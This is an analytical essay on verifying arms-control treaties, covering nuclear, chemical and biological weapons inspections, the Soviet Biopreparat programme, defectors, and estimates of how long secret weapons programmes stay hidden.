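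In 1993 the IAEA began to work out how to check that a state's list was complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit a much wider range of places at 24 hours' notice. They can ask to take samples anywhere in the country, although a state that can't provide access may offer an alternative. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium that the state hasn't explained.

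The agency still has to know where to take swipe samples. Baker concludes that it gets most of its leads on hidden sites from national intelligence services, which share them when they choose to. These services use spies, trade records and satellites, and they had some success tracking the Khan network. Inspectors can then provide evidence that other governments believe, which intelligence services often can't do because their methods are secret.

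Baker reports that no state is known to have built or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or bomb material while under an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the record can't include undiscovered plants, and a government that plans to build a secret plant has good reason not to accept the protocol. The main test so far has been Iran, where inspectors detected some undeclared activities under the protocol but never learned all the details.

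American intelligence wrongly reported a weapons programme in Iraq twelve years after missing a real one. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), investigators later established that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons in 2003, although it planned to resume work once sanctions ended. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding any stockpiles. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later.

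The earlier failure helped cause the later one. Iraq had hidden its programme before 1991 and kept hiding parts of it afterwards, which inspectors learned of only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled the country in 1995. American analysts therefore expected to find little direct evidence, and they took its scarcity as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well.

The more likely a search was to find a hidden programme, the more reassuring it should be when it finds nothing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such a programme exists. If a search that would detect it four times out of five finds nothing, the chance should fall to about 17 percent. If the search would detect it only one time in five, the chance should fall only to about 44 percent. An analyst who believes that the other side can hide everything will learn nothing from any search, and no amount of cooperation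 will change his mind.

Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors with permanent access to every possible site in Iraq would have satisfied Washington, despite the common claim that inspectors can't prove a negative. They point out that the American-led Iraq Survey Group did settle the question of Iraq's weapons after the invasion. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, so its success shows that such a search was technically possible but doesn't show that Saddam Hussein could have agreed to one.

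### Why honest governments keep inspectors out

Saddam Hussein had reasons to obstruct inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide. The United States was helping his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also protected him. Any inspection of the palaces or this office could have helped someone kill him, and nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

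Coe and Vaynman think the same problem explains why arms control is rare in general. In their model, one state might arm in secret while a rival watches it. Let λ be the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period and τ the chance that the rival notices work that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most the rival can offer for compliance, *G* is what the cheater gains by succeeding, and *k* is the cost of the work. Leaving out the model's discount for future benefits, the state stays honest if

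[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

The left side is the cheater's expected loss, because the deal ends if the rival notices the work or if the new weapon appears. The right side is his expected gain. In a made-up case where λ is 0.1, *k* is 1, *S* is 10 and *G* is 50, the rival needs at least a one in three chance of noticing. If the weapon is more valuable and *G* is 80, the rival needs a two in three chance.

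Inspections can raise τ, but inspectors also see other things, such as where a base is weakly defended. Beyond some level of openness, the rival gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Suppose this happens in the made-up case once τ passes one half. A deal is then possible for the less valuable weapon, because any τ between one third and one half is acceptable to both sides. For the more valuable weapon, every level of inspection is either too weak to satisfy the rival or too dangerous for the state being inspected.

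The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating. So willingness to cheat does not by itself rule out an agreement. The prospects for one depend on whether the forbidden work is done near other secrets. Enrichment plants are few and large, and in many countries civilian companies run them. If anyone could freely make the material for bombs, a ban on assembling them would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to search military bases.

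A country may also refuse inspections to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the size and number of their battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, which Britain refused to allow. The Admiralty said Britain's military stocks had run dangerously low, and Britain didn't want France to find out that the British promise of protection against Germany was nearly worthless.

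The argument fits these cases well but doesn't explain everything. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between transparency and security, the Iraq war would have been avoided. That seems too strong, because removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, and perfect inspections would not have changed that aim. A government that dislikes an agreement can also demand inspections it knows the other side will refuse, or cite secrecy as an excuse, and historians can't always tell such tactics from real fear.

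### Counting warheads through a canister

Negotiators can sometimes design an inspection that reveals less. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In the first round of talks, the United States had asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have visited factories working on stealth aircraft and radar.

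The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25. Soviet crews carried the SS-25 in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, and the Americans worried that some canisters might hold an SS-20. Opening every canister would have let the Americans examine a modern missile that the treaty did not cover.

The solution was possible because an SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 only one. Warheads give off neutrons, which pass through a canister's walls. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* reports that in the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s and measured the neutrons coming from each type. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks for later inspections.

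At a converted base, inspectors then measured each canister from the outside while their hosts watched. If the reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark, they accepted the missile as an SS-25. If not, the Soviet side had to open the canister. If all the warheads gave off about the same number of neutrons, an SS-20 would exceed the benchmark by about 200 percent, well outside the tolerance. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened whatever the readings were, in case someone had found a way to fool the detector.

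The two sides took a similar approach at a Soviet missile factory. American monitors lived nearby and checked what left through the gates, using a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

By the end of May 1991, both countries had destroyed all the missiles they had declared and had used every short-notice inspection the treaty allowed in its first three years. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the neutron detector under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

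The detector helped produce the agreement, but Coe and Vaynman found that Soviet political leaders had also changed their minds about inspections. The leaders had decided that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing if the Americans saw it but wouldn't affect the balance of power.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. Russia later developed a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned, and the United States publicly accused it of a violation every year from 2014 to 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors, using national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence). Russia denied the violation and kept the missile,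 and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### Three inspections or seven

In the talks on banning nuclear tests, the two sides understood the technical problem fairly well and still couldn't agree. Seismographs can pick up an underground explosion from far away, but in the early 1960s their readings didn't always distinguish one from an earthquake. Inspectors would have had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor to make sure. Soviet scientists had already agreed with Western ones on a system for monitoring tests, and according to the Hoover Institution's history of the talks, the governments came close to an agreement in 1960.

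The two sides argued mainly over how many visits to allow per year. The United States had wanted as many as 20. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, then withdrew the offer in 1961 and said that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies", according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three. Kennedy replied, in a letter published by the American Presidency Project, that the United States had already lowered its demand from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. In February 1963 it lowered the number again, to seven.

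An article in War on the Rocks describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither number came from seismology. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy administration officials disagreed about the number they needed.

How much difference it makes to have seven inspections a year instead of three depends on how many suspicious tremors instruments can rule out. Suppose the Soviet Union held one secret test in a year with 100 suspicious tremors. Inspectors who visited three tremors at random would have a 3 percent chance of finding the test, and seven visits would raise that to 7 percent. If better instruments could rule out 90 of the tremors, the chances would be 30 and 70 percent. Three inspections with the better instruments would be far more likely to find the test than seven without them.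 Even a 30 percent risk of being caught might deter a government that had a lot to lose, especially if it needed several tests to develop a weapon.

In April 1963 the two sides came closer still. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that month, cites unnamed sources who said Britain and the United States had offered to spread about 30 inspections over seven years. That was just over four a year, compared with the three a year the Soviet Union had offered. But by then Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw his offer.

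The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, so it required no inspectors on anyone's territory. It ended most of the radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on to explode more than a thousand nuclear devices underground. A comprehensive ban would probably have restrained them more, even if a few small tests had gone undetected.

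### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most ambitious inspection rules of any treaty that covers most of the world. Eight countries declared a total of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of all of it. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline.

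The convention provides for challenge inspections to look for undeclared weapons. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. To address the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, the convention lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in more than 25 years, even though the United States has formally accused several members of violations, including Russia, Syria and Iran. This is probably because a request is risky for the government that makes it. Suppose a government is 70 percent sure that a site is illegal, and inspectors would find proof at an illegal site half the time. They would then find no proof 65 percent of the time, and the suspect could claim that they had cleared it. The accuser might also have to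 reveal how it knew about the site, and could face a request in return.

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW experts soon found gaps in the declaration. Syria amended it repeatedly, but its answers often raised new questions, and samples from some sites contained traces of nerve agents that it hadn't declared there.

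In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The OPCW's members took until 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let the inspectors in, and the OPCW said it had information about more than 100 further sites that might have been part of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

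The inspectors met the arms controllers' standard. They noticed that something was missing, and early enough for governments to act, but the governments disagreed about what to do. The convention probably still reduced the harm. Most chemical attacks in Syria after 2014 used chlorine, an industrial chemical much less deadly than sarin. Without the 2013 agreement, the Syrian government would have had its whole stockpile to use.

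In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Less than six months later someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but a woman who later came into contact with the discarded poison died. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from another nerve agent in this group. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks and says it never had a Novichok programme.

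Novichok agents were not on the convention's lists of chemicals to monitor until its members added some of them in 2019, although the convention had always banned the use of any poison as a weapon. Listing them earlier would hardly have helped inspectors find the poisons used in these two cases. An assassin needs a few grams at most, which any well-equipped chemical laboratory can make and hide, and no inspectorate has ever aimed to detect so little. Laboratories identified the poison within weeks in both cases, but they had samples to test only because someone had already used it.

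## Can a ban hold without inspectors?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors like those who check chemical stockpiles. It relies on its members to obey it and on their intelligence services to notice when others don't. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto an investigation of a suspected violation.

### Why the treaty has no inspectorate

The main negotiators of the convention could accept a treaty without inspections. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His government doubted that the weapons were much use, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Since it was giving up its programme whatever others did, it had little to lose from a treaty it couldn't verify. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory, so insisting on them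 would probably have prevented a treaty.

Members later agreed to send each other annual reports on their biological research, known as confidence-building measures. More than 110 members submitted one in 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's annual compliance report (2025). That was more than in earlier years, but about two in five members sent nothing. No international body checks whether the reports are true. In its only report, from 1990, North Korea said it had nothing relevant to declare.

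### Why biology is harder to inspect than uranium

The Biological Weapons Convention mostly defines what it bans by purpose and quantity. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a meeting report by the analyst Richard Guthrie, explains this rule, known as the general purpose criterion. Members may hold things relevant to biological weapons only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The rule covers even germs that nobody has discovered yet, so it doesn't go out of date. But it also means that an inspector who finds a dangerous bacterium has to work out why the laboratory is growing it.

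An inspector can't tell from a plant's equipment whether it is making a medicine or a weapon, because the same machines can make either. Fluegel (2025) writes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that this is why some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records. This method fails for biological weapons because germs multiply. A culture that doubles every hour grows about a millionfold in 20 hours, so a government could destroy all but one vial of its stock the day before a visit and regrow it afterwards. No amount of a living agent can serve as a threshold like the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA tries not to lose track of.

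Inspectors also can't rely on watching a few large sites. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Zakaria and Naik (2025) argue that visiting only the laboratories with the highest safety rating would miss too much, since a weapon could come from a less secure laboratory or a network of small ones. They also warn that lists of dangerous organisms can create a false sense of security, because researchers may be able to turn a harmless organism into a deadly one.

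One proposal would combine many kinds of evidence, including unusual outbreaks, odd purchases and the reports that countries already send to the World Health Organization. A central body would then grade each country on a scale from full compliance to deliberate violation, to distinguish countries that can't afford good biosecurity from those that are cheating. The scale seems better suited to finding the first kind, because a government with a secret weapons programme could still pass excellent biosecurity laws and submit its reports on time.

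### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and receive other countries' ratifications. It signed in 1972 and a year later set up Biopreparat, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes as a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as a cover for weapons work. The company had some forty research and production facilities, a dozen of them major. About half its staff developed weapons while the rest worked on cures and antidotes, which presumably made the cover more convincing.

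Biopreparat was only part of the programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 civilian institutes and plants, some under the Academy of Sciences or the ministries of health and agriculture. Staff numbers are less certain. *Biopreparat*, on the commentary site CounterVortex, repeats an estimate of 30,000 people at Biopreparat and another 10,000 working directly for the Defence Ministry.

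The violation lasted nearly two decades, and for most of that time other governments knew little about it. That changed in 1989, when a scientist from the programme defected to Britain, according to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015).

The one strong clue had been an outbreak of anthrax that killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Inspectors with a right to visit could have tested both explanations within weeks. Instead, the dispute lasted until the 1990s, when researchers showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

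Soviet officials appear to have increased their production of anthrax because they wrongly believed the United States was cheating in the same way, according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the Soviet programme. The two historians suggest that American intelligence encouraged this belief by spreading false stories about a secret American programme, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

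If they are right, the Soviets broke the treaty partly because they feared their rival was cheating, which fits the sceptic's strongest argument. But the rival wasn't cheating, and a treaty with inspectors would have given Soviet officials a way to check. They might not have trusted the result, just as American analysts later refused to believe that Iraq had nothing to hide.

Inspectors might also have exposed the Soviet programme, because it was so big. Suppose a country has 2,000 laboratories and plants that could do weapons work, inspectors visit 50 of them at random each year, and a visit exposes illegal work half the time. Inspectors would then have about a 1 percent chance per year of exposing a programme at one site. For a programme at 50 sites, the chance would be 47 percent in the first year and 85 percent within three years. So even inspections too sparse to catch a small project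 could expose a programme large enough to arm a superpower, provided that inspectors could choose where to go.

The Soviet violation is the sceptics' best evidence. The Soviet government helped write the treaty, then broke it while still presenting itself as one of the treaty's guardians. The treaty did force the government to hide its weapons programme, which made the work less efficient, although it would surely have kept such a programme secret anyway.

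### Yeltsin's admission and the visits that followed

On 11 April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, confirmed that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered an end to it. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open biological sites to one another, in what became known as the trilateral process. American and British teams visited civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain. Visits to military laboratories were supposed to follow, but the three governments couldn't agree on rules for them, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s.

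The visits thus covered the places where Russia had the least reason to refuse access. By then, many civilian institutes wanted foreign grants and partners, but the military institutes, which had led the programme, did not. Key military sites are still closed to outsiders, according to the State Department.

According to Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control, a military laboratory may refuse visitors to protect defence secrets that have nothing to do with illegal weapons. But a laboratory that had never stopped its weapons work would also refuse them, and outsiders could not tell the two cases apart.

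### Accusations that nobody can settle

The State Department now says that Russia absorbed the Soviet biological weapons programme instead of dismantling it, and that it maintains an offensive programme. It cites as evidence Russia's secrecy and the costly renovation of an institute at Sergiyev Posad that once developed viruses as weapons. It also accuses North Korea of running an offensive programme.

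Its findings on two other countries are less certain. It says that China had a programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but that it is unclear whether China ever eliminated the programme. It alleges that Iran still intends to do research for offensive purposes, but says it is unclear whether the leadership has ordered anyone to keep that option open.

All four deny having biological weapons programmes. China says it has never had one. Iran has told other members that it has carried out only "some defensive studies". Russia in turn accuses the United States of financing laboratories in Ukraine to develop components of biological weapons. Ukraine denies this, and in March 2022 the UN said it had no information about such a violation. That November the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for a commission of inquiry.

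The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing head of US national intelligence, published material about some 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. The Biological Weapons Convention permits research on pathogens for peaceful purposes, so the number of laboratories doesn't show whether the research violated it.

In testimony published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg traces such Soviet accusations back to a campaign that began in 1949. It accused the United States of using biological weapons all over the world, most famously in the Korean War. Leitenberg calls every accusation a fabrication.

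American findings also deserve some caution, because they rest partly on secret evidence and come from one government judging its rivals. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* records that in 2003 the State Department accused Cuba of at least a limited effort to develop biological weapons, which Cuba denied. The department later stopped making that claim. It has also changed which countries it discusses. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) notes that the biological weapons section of the department's report covered only Russia in 2018 and several more countries a year later.

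The lack of inspectors therefore also hurts honest governments. A country that has done nothing wrong has no neutral body to clear it, and other members have to decide whose intelligence service to believe.

### Did the treaty prevent anything?

Most countries have never built biological weapons. Guthrie, in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), calls this an underlying success because many commentators had expected the weapons to become widespread. He gives the convention a major share of the credit. Even the strict American compliance report accuses only two of the convention's 189 members of having an offensive programme now.

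No government claims a right to these weapons either. Eight of the nine nuclear states openly acknowledge their arsenals, but even the Soviet Union disguised its biological programme as a drug company. A weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, so a government that can't admit to having biological weapons loses much of the reason for wanting them.

Two other explanations could account for the same record even if the treaty had no effect. The first is that armed forces never much wanted the weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that releases them. The American military argued for years about whether germ weapons had any role in war. The United States gave them up before the treaty existed, and Britain had also abandoned its offensive programme by then. Both countries would probably have gone without these weapons even if there had been no treaty.

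But the Soviet leaders found the weapons attractive enough to pay for dozens of facilities. South Africa, which was a member of the convention, and Iraq, which had signed but not ratified it, also had programmes in the 1980s. Poorer states without nuclear weapons showed less interest than one might have expected, especially when people were calling biological weapons the poor man's atomic bomb. Doubts about the weapons' military value explain the restraint of the nuclear powers better than that of other states.

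The second rival explanation is that the weapons are too hard to make, which Ouagrham-Gormley's history of five programmes supports. Difficulty helps explain why so few programmes produced anything useful. It explains less well why so few governments tried, because it can't have deterred those that thought the weapons were easy to make. If difficulty had been the main barrier, we would expect a long list of failed programmes, as there is for nuclear weapons. The known list is short, although some programmes may have left no trace, since a failed biological programme is easier to hide than a failed nuclear one.

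So the treaty probably deserves part of the credit, mainly for restraining governments with a mild interest in the weapons. It gave them a reason not to start a programme and less cause to fear that a neighbour would. It did very little to stop governments that had already decided to have the weapons. Nobody can say how many governments had only a mild interest, because a country that never starts a programme rarely records why.

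### The attempt to add inspections

In the 1990s members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention. It would have required them to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits from an international body. In 2001 the United States refused to support the text, and the talks stopped. American officials said the visits would not catch cheats and would put defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this amounts to saying that the inspections were both too weak and too revealing.

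Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven topics, including compliance, scientific advice and aid to poorer countries. It decides by consensus, so any member can block its report.

In September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". More than two months later, Fluegel could find no further action. He still thought the speech was a useful opening, because American officials had been lukewarm about binding verification for decades.

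AI could help analysts search publications and other open sources for hints of a hidden programme, but Fluegel reports that no expert expects it to solve the verification problem alone. AI can't inspect a laboratory whose owner refuses access, and it would need data that rival governments all accepted as genuine.

According to CBW Events, the working group failed to finish its report in December 2025, so it added a session in February 2026. At that session, the United States proposed verifying compliance only with the convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy existing ones. Many delegations wanted verification to cover more. In August, the American delegation also raised questions about the words "legally-binding", despite the president's promise of enforcement.

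On the second day of the August session, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, announced that members had agreed on 90.6 percent of the text. The agreement is provisional, and members can withdraw it if the whole report fails. The percentage is also a poor measure of how close they were to finishing, because they had left some of the hardest disputes for last, including trade sanctions and export controls, the role of consensus in the new bodies, and the powers of the annual meeting of members. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, while most other delegations broadly supported the draft.

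Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he was optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*. Even full agreement would not create an inspectorate. Under the draft, the next review conference, in 2027, would set up another working group to discuss what verification measures might be possible.

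## Do people inside secret programmes expose them?

Other governments learned most of what they know about the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it. A government that breaks a ban has to recruit staff, and any of them may talk, whether or not the treaty provides for inspectors. Insider sources like these have exposed several large weapons programmes, but usually after many years.

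| Insider source | What they exposed | Year | Years it had run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordechai Vanunu | Israeli nuclear weapons | 1986 | 28 |
| Vladimir Pasechnik | Soviet biological weapons | 1989 | 16 |
| Ken Alibek | Soviet biological weapons | 1992 | 19 |
| Hussein Kamel | Iraqi biological weapons | 1995 | 10 |
| The Tinner family | Khan's nuclear sales | about 2000 | about 13 |

The last column counts from the start of work on Israel's reactor in 1958, the founding of Biopreparat in 1973, Iraq's resumption of biological weapons work in 1985, and Khan's first sale to Iran in about 1987.

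### What the insiders revealed

Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989 he travelled to Paris on business, contacted the British embassy and defected. He told British intelligence that the supposed drug company was developing weapons, on a much larger scale than Western analysts had thought. Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, toured American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991, expecting to find the secret programme his superiors had told him about. He found none, which he later gave as one of his reasons for moving to the United States in 1992. There he described the Soviet programme in more detail than Pasechnik had. Visits too limited to catch a violator may still show visitors that their own government has misled them.

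Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, where he secretly took about 60 photographs. The Sunday Times published his account in October 1986, and experts estimated from it that Israel might have 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Israeli agents had already lured him to Rome and kidnapped him. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he hadn't exposed a violation of it, and Israel kept its weapons.

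Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons industries. By July 1995 UN inspectors had traced so many imports of bacterial growth medium that Iraq admitted making biological agents. Kamel fled to Jordan in August, and Iraq then admitted that it had also put the agents into bombs and missile warheads. He told inspectors that Iraq had since destroyed its weapons, which was largely true. American officials who cited him before the 2003 war as proof that Iraq concealed its weapons programmes did not mention that he had said this. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

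The Tinners, the Swiss suppliers who helped the CIA follow the Khan network, also suffered for it. Leonard Weiss, reviewing David Albright's book *Peddling Peril* (2010), writes that Swiss prosecutors accused them of breaking nonproliferation laws and of espionage, because they had worked for the CIA. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted all three but spared them further time in prison. The CIA had infiltrated Khan's network decades earlier, when the network was still buying for Pakistan. Weiss suggests that governments made no arrests then partly because arrests might have exposed the agents. Officials who act on a secret report may expose its source, but the report is of little use if they do nothing.

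Only the Tinners' information came early enough to stop a customer, Libya, from getting a weapon. The others talked after the weapons already existed.

### Curveball

An insider source can also lie. In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer asked for asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. The Germans passed his account to American military intelligence, which code-named him Curveball, but didn't let American officers question him. Colin Powell used the story in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The invading forces found no such laboratories, and in 2011 the engineer told the Guardian that he had made them up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

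American officials found him believable partly because Kamel's defection had shown that Iraq had hidden biological weapons work. Laboratories on trucks would also have explained why inspectors found nothing. But inspectors could check some of his claims. When a UN team visited the site where he said he had worked, they found a wall blocking the route he had described for the trucks. The team reported this before the invasion, but the report had no effect.

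### Recruiting 300 people in secret

If one specialist in five accepts an offer to join a forbidden project, a team of 300 means approaching 1,500 people. Suppose each of them independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the approach. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1,500, or about 3 in 10 million. Smaller teams do much better:

| Team | Approaches | Nobody reports, at 1 percent each | Nobody reports, at 0.1 percent each |
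|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 78 percent | 97.5 percent |
| 50 | 250 | 8 percent | 78 percent |
| 300 | 1,500 | 3 in 10 million | 22 percent |

To have an even chance of recruiting 300 people unnoticed, a group has to keep the risk of exposure from each approach below about 1 in 2,200. That would be very hard for a private group, which has to approach strangers.

A government that breaks a ban is in a much better position to keep its programme secret, because it can hire people before it tells them about the weapon. Its police also guard it, so anyone who wants to report the programme has to reach a foreign government.

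If 30,000 people worked at Biopreparat for the 16 years before Pasechnik left, there was one known exposure in 480,000 person-years, or about 2 per million people per year. If each employee had had even a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the programme each year, Western governments would have received about 30 reports a year, the first probably within weeks.

This estimate is rough. The company started smaller, and about half its staff did civilian work, so many may not have known about the weapons. With only one exposure to count, the true rate could also be several times higher or lower. But even if only 5,000 people knew, the rate was about 12 per million, some 80 times lower than 0.1 percent. Soviet citizens couldn't travel freely, and those who went abroad usually left their families behind.

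At a rate of 2 exposures per million people per year, a team of 300 working for five years would have a 0.3 percent chance of being exposed by an insider. Other governments can't count on insiders to reveal a project of that size in a state like the Soviet Union.

### Leak rates in a democracy

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated leak rates from three American secrets that came out. He wanted to show that huge plots, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed secret. The first case was the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from men with syphilis for 25 years. The third was faulty forensic work at the FBI, which a scientist there exposed six years after he first complained about it.

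Grimes assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and used this to calculate a yearly leak rate per person. The rate was about 4 per million in both the surveillance and syphilis cases, and 245 per million in the FBI case. The same method gives about 1.5 per million for Biopreparat. That is far below the FBI rate, but the other two are only about three times as high, so on these numbers a police state doesn't always keep secrets much better than an American agency.

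The numbers probably understate the difference. In the surveillance case, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's employees, though most knew nothing about the programme. He did this deliberately, to be generous to the conspirators. If only 1,000 people knew, the rate would be about 120 per million.

Even in Grimes's model, small groups can keep secrets. At his lowest leak rate, up to 2,531 people could work for five years with no more than a 5 percent risk of exposure, and 628 people could do so for 20 years. The chance that someone in a team of 300 would expose the secret within five years ranges from 0.6 percent at the lowest rate to about 30 percent at the highest.

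Critics have attacked both the formula and its inputs. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called the research flawed, and commenters in PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016) described the input values as unsupportable. One error is that, when conspirators die off, the formula makes the chance that the secret has already come out rise for 29 years and then fall, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. The error makes no difference for a team of constant size, and Grimes removes it in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, by adding up the risk over time.

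The choice of cases is a more serious problem. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* points out that it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed. Suppose 100 secret programmes each have a 1 percent chance of exposure over ten years, and one is exposed at the end of that period. A researcher who studies only that one, and assumes that its chance of exposure had reached one half by then, will estimate a leak rate about 70 times too high. Grimes concedes that using exposed cases may bias his estimate, but thinks his generous staff counts more than make up for it. Nobody can check whether they do without a list of the secrets that people kept. The Biopreparat estimate has the same bias.

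### Citizens as inspectors

Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project, wanted treaties to make insider reports more likely. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) argued that technical inspection was good enough to reduce nuclear arsenals to a few percent of their size but not to abolish them, because a state that had hidden even a few bombs could blackmail the rest once they had disarmed. He therefore proposed that a disarmament treaty require each member to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority, so that such reports would no longer be treason.

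In the 1950s the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed that the UN reward informants and arrange asylum for them and their families. In 1961 Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and would get back if the report proved false. Joseph Rotblat was wary of rewards because they might encourage false reports.

He cited a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies as evidence that people would do their duty. In each country, at least half of respondents said they would report an attempt to make nuclear weapons secretly. Among scientists and engineers, 84 percent said so, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. But saying this to a pollster carries no risk, whereas Soviet scientists who reported Biopreparat would have risked prison or worse.

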